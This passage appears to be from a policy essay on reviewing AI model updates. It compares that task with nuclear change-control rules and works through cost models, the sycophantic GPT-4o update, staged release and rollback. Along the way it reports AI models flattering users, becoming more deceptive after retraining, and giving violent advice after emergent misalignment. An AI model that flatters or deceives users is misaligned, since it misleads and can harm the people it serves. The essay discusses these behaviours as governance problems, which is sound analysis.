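This limits what a gate can do, but people have already thought of many of the hazards that go unevaluated. OpenAI staff had discussed flattery in GPT-4o before the April update, and published literature already described the dangers behind most of the reactive chemical incidents. Also, with a 5% risk and the other figures unchanged, review only has to catch more than 10% of harmful changes to be worthwhile.

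A developer could raise $d$ by bringing in people with different knowledge. A specialist in eating disorders would be more likely than a security engineer to ask whether a more encouraging homework assistant might praise fasting. For hazards that even specialists miss, the developer has to rely on monitoring and rollback.

### Delays to safety fixes

A rule that holds every change affecting an unevaluated hazard for review would also delay fixes. When OpenAI learned that GPT-4o was flattering users, it changed the system prompt within days. Under such a rule, the flattery would have continued while OpenAI waited for a review of that change.

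The problem could arise under existing law. Ferrario and Hatherley's list of changes relevant to the conformity assessment of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act includes new risk controls and updates that respond to newly observed failures. Such a fix could therefore require a reassessment if it affects compliance in a way the provider did not plan.

In the cost model, the cost of delay, $C$, includes the harm that continues during a review. If a fault causes $2 million of harm a week and the review takes two weeks, $C$ rises from $1 million to $5 million. The developer should then hold the fix only if it has more than a 6.25% chance of worsening another hazard.

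A rule could exempt a return to an earlier snapshot and let developers release urgent fixes at once, with a review soon afterwards. The US Energy Department's rule for its nuclear facilities similarly puts immediate safety first and evaluation afterwards.

The exemption for safety fixes needs a deadline for the later review, because a company could label an ordinary update a safety fix. Developers can also be wrong about whether a genuine fix has worked, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with models they retrained on good conversations.

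### Changes that might affect anything

Almost any retraining might affect almost any behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that later training alters the same weights that encode a model's refusals, and nothing protects them. Domingues and colleagues found that training on wrong maths answers made models more deceptive. If a rule covered every change that "might" affect an unevaluated hazard, a cautious developer would have to hold every update for review.

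The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, eased a similar difficulty in 1999 by allowing minimal increases in risk. AI rules could instead have staff hold a change only if they can name a hazard and either explain how the change might worsen it or point to some evidence that it has. The April update to GPT-4o would have met this test. The hazard was flattery, and training on users' ratings tends to reward compliments. Some testers also felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Updating the model's knowledge of football results would not normally meet the test.

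This narrower rule would miss effects that nobody can explain beforehand. Before researchers reported emergent misalignment in 2025, few developers would have suspected that training on insecure code could produce violent advice. Better technology might eventually help. For models that keep learning during use, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating the parts that encode safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update. It says neither approach is mature.

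### Incentives to leave hazards unnamed

A company has a reason not to name a hazard if naming it can delay a release. In a joint paper that Google filed in Germany, developers asked the EU to remove "large-scale discrimination" from the draft code's list of systemic risks. They argued that discrimination depends heavily on how a system is deployed and is especially difficult to measure in the model alone.

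This is partly true, since a model can do more damage ranking job applicants than writing poems. But removing the hazard from the list does not make it easier to measure. Discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess under the final code, though the paper does not show that lobbying caused the omission.

Lawmakers can name hazards themselves. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law on chatbots and minors that restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic responses and the encouragement of suicide or disordered eating. It takes effect on 1 June 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law covers the faults of both the GPT-4o update and the homework assistant. Banning harmful answers does not by itself require companies to test for them, but a company that serves teenagers would struggle to claim it had never considered these hazards.

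Regulators could also make it safer for companies to disclose hazards than to omit them. A company that named a hazard might only have to release the change in stages, but it could be penalised for leaving out one its staff had discussed. However, staff might then stop writing down their worries, so the rule would work best if users, outside researchers and employees could also add hazards to the list.

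### The nuclear test applied to GPT-4o

The nuclear criterion on accidents of a different type is hard to apply to the April update to GPT-4o because OpenAI had no document with the legal role of a safety analysis report.

If a regulator used OpenAI's three tracked categories as the baseline, the baseline would omit harmful flattery, which might then look like a different type of accident. The same is true of most other harms a chatbot can cause, including bad medical advice and encouragement of extreme dieting. But GPT-4o could already flatter users before the update, so it did not clearly create a new possibility.

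The regulator could instead use OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Flattery would then be a listed hazard, and the question would be whether the update increased its frequency more than minimally. OpenAI had no release test that could determine this. Under either document, the update could have gone ahead without approval.

The nuclear criteria on safety equipment may be more useful. If OpenAI had recorded before April that its primary reward signal restrained flattery, adding a competing signal based on users' ratings would have resembled joining two separate cooling systems with a pipe. Reviewers could have questioned the change without predicting exactly what ChatGPT would say. But OpenAI described the primary signal's role only after the failure, and may not have known earlier how much depended on that signal.

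AI developers mostly lack two things that nuclear operators have. The first is a binding list of analysed accidents, which the NRC can enforce. The reports that companies prepare under the EU code come closest, but each company decides which hazards to add to the four compulsory ones. The second is the ability to predict the effects of a change. Nuclear engineers can usually predict what a new valve or pipe will do, although they sometimes get it badly wrong, as they did with the steam generators at San Onofre. AI developers usually have to train and test a model to find out how an update has changed its behaviour.

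### Where staged release and rollback help

AI developers also have advantages that nuclear operators lack. They can run an updated model on millions of test prompts before any user sees it, while a nuclear operator can't build a spare reactor to see how it fails. A developer that hosts its own model can also release a new version to 1% of users and withdraw it within about a day.

These advantages reduce $L$ in the cost model. Suppose a staged release would reveal a fault early enough to cut the loss from $200 million to $20 million. Even with a 5% risk, a review before release would then prevent only another $0.4 million in expected losses, which is less than the delay would cost. When harms appear quickly and the developer can reverse them, a staged release may therefore be better than holding the change for review.

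A trial on a small share of users works only if staff look for the harm. OpenAI's trial of the April update looked mainly at whether users liked the model. At the time, 1% of ChatGPT's users was about 5 million people. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the rate OpenAI later estimated for its users, that would be about 3,500 people. Clinicians could have compared a sample of these people's conversations with conversations on the old version, subject to privacy rules.

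A short trial can miss some harms. Emotional dependence, for example, may take months to develop, so a two-week trial could end before anyone noticed it. A developer could extend the trial for changes that affect this hazard, but that would delay the full release about as long as a thorough review would.

Other changes are difficult or impossible to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot retrieve the copies. If an AI agent sends money to a fraudster or deletes a company's records, restoring the model's previous snapshot does not reverse the action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also points out that stopping a robot immediately can be dangerous if it is balancing or carrying a load. In these cases the possible loss stays high even with a staged release, so the argument for reviewing a change beforehand is much stronger than for a change to a chatbot's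 tone.
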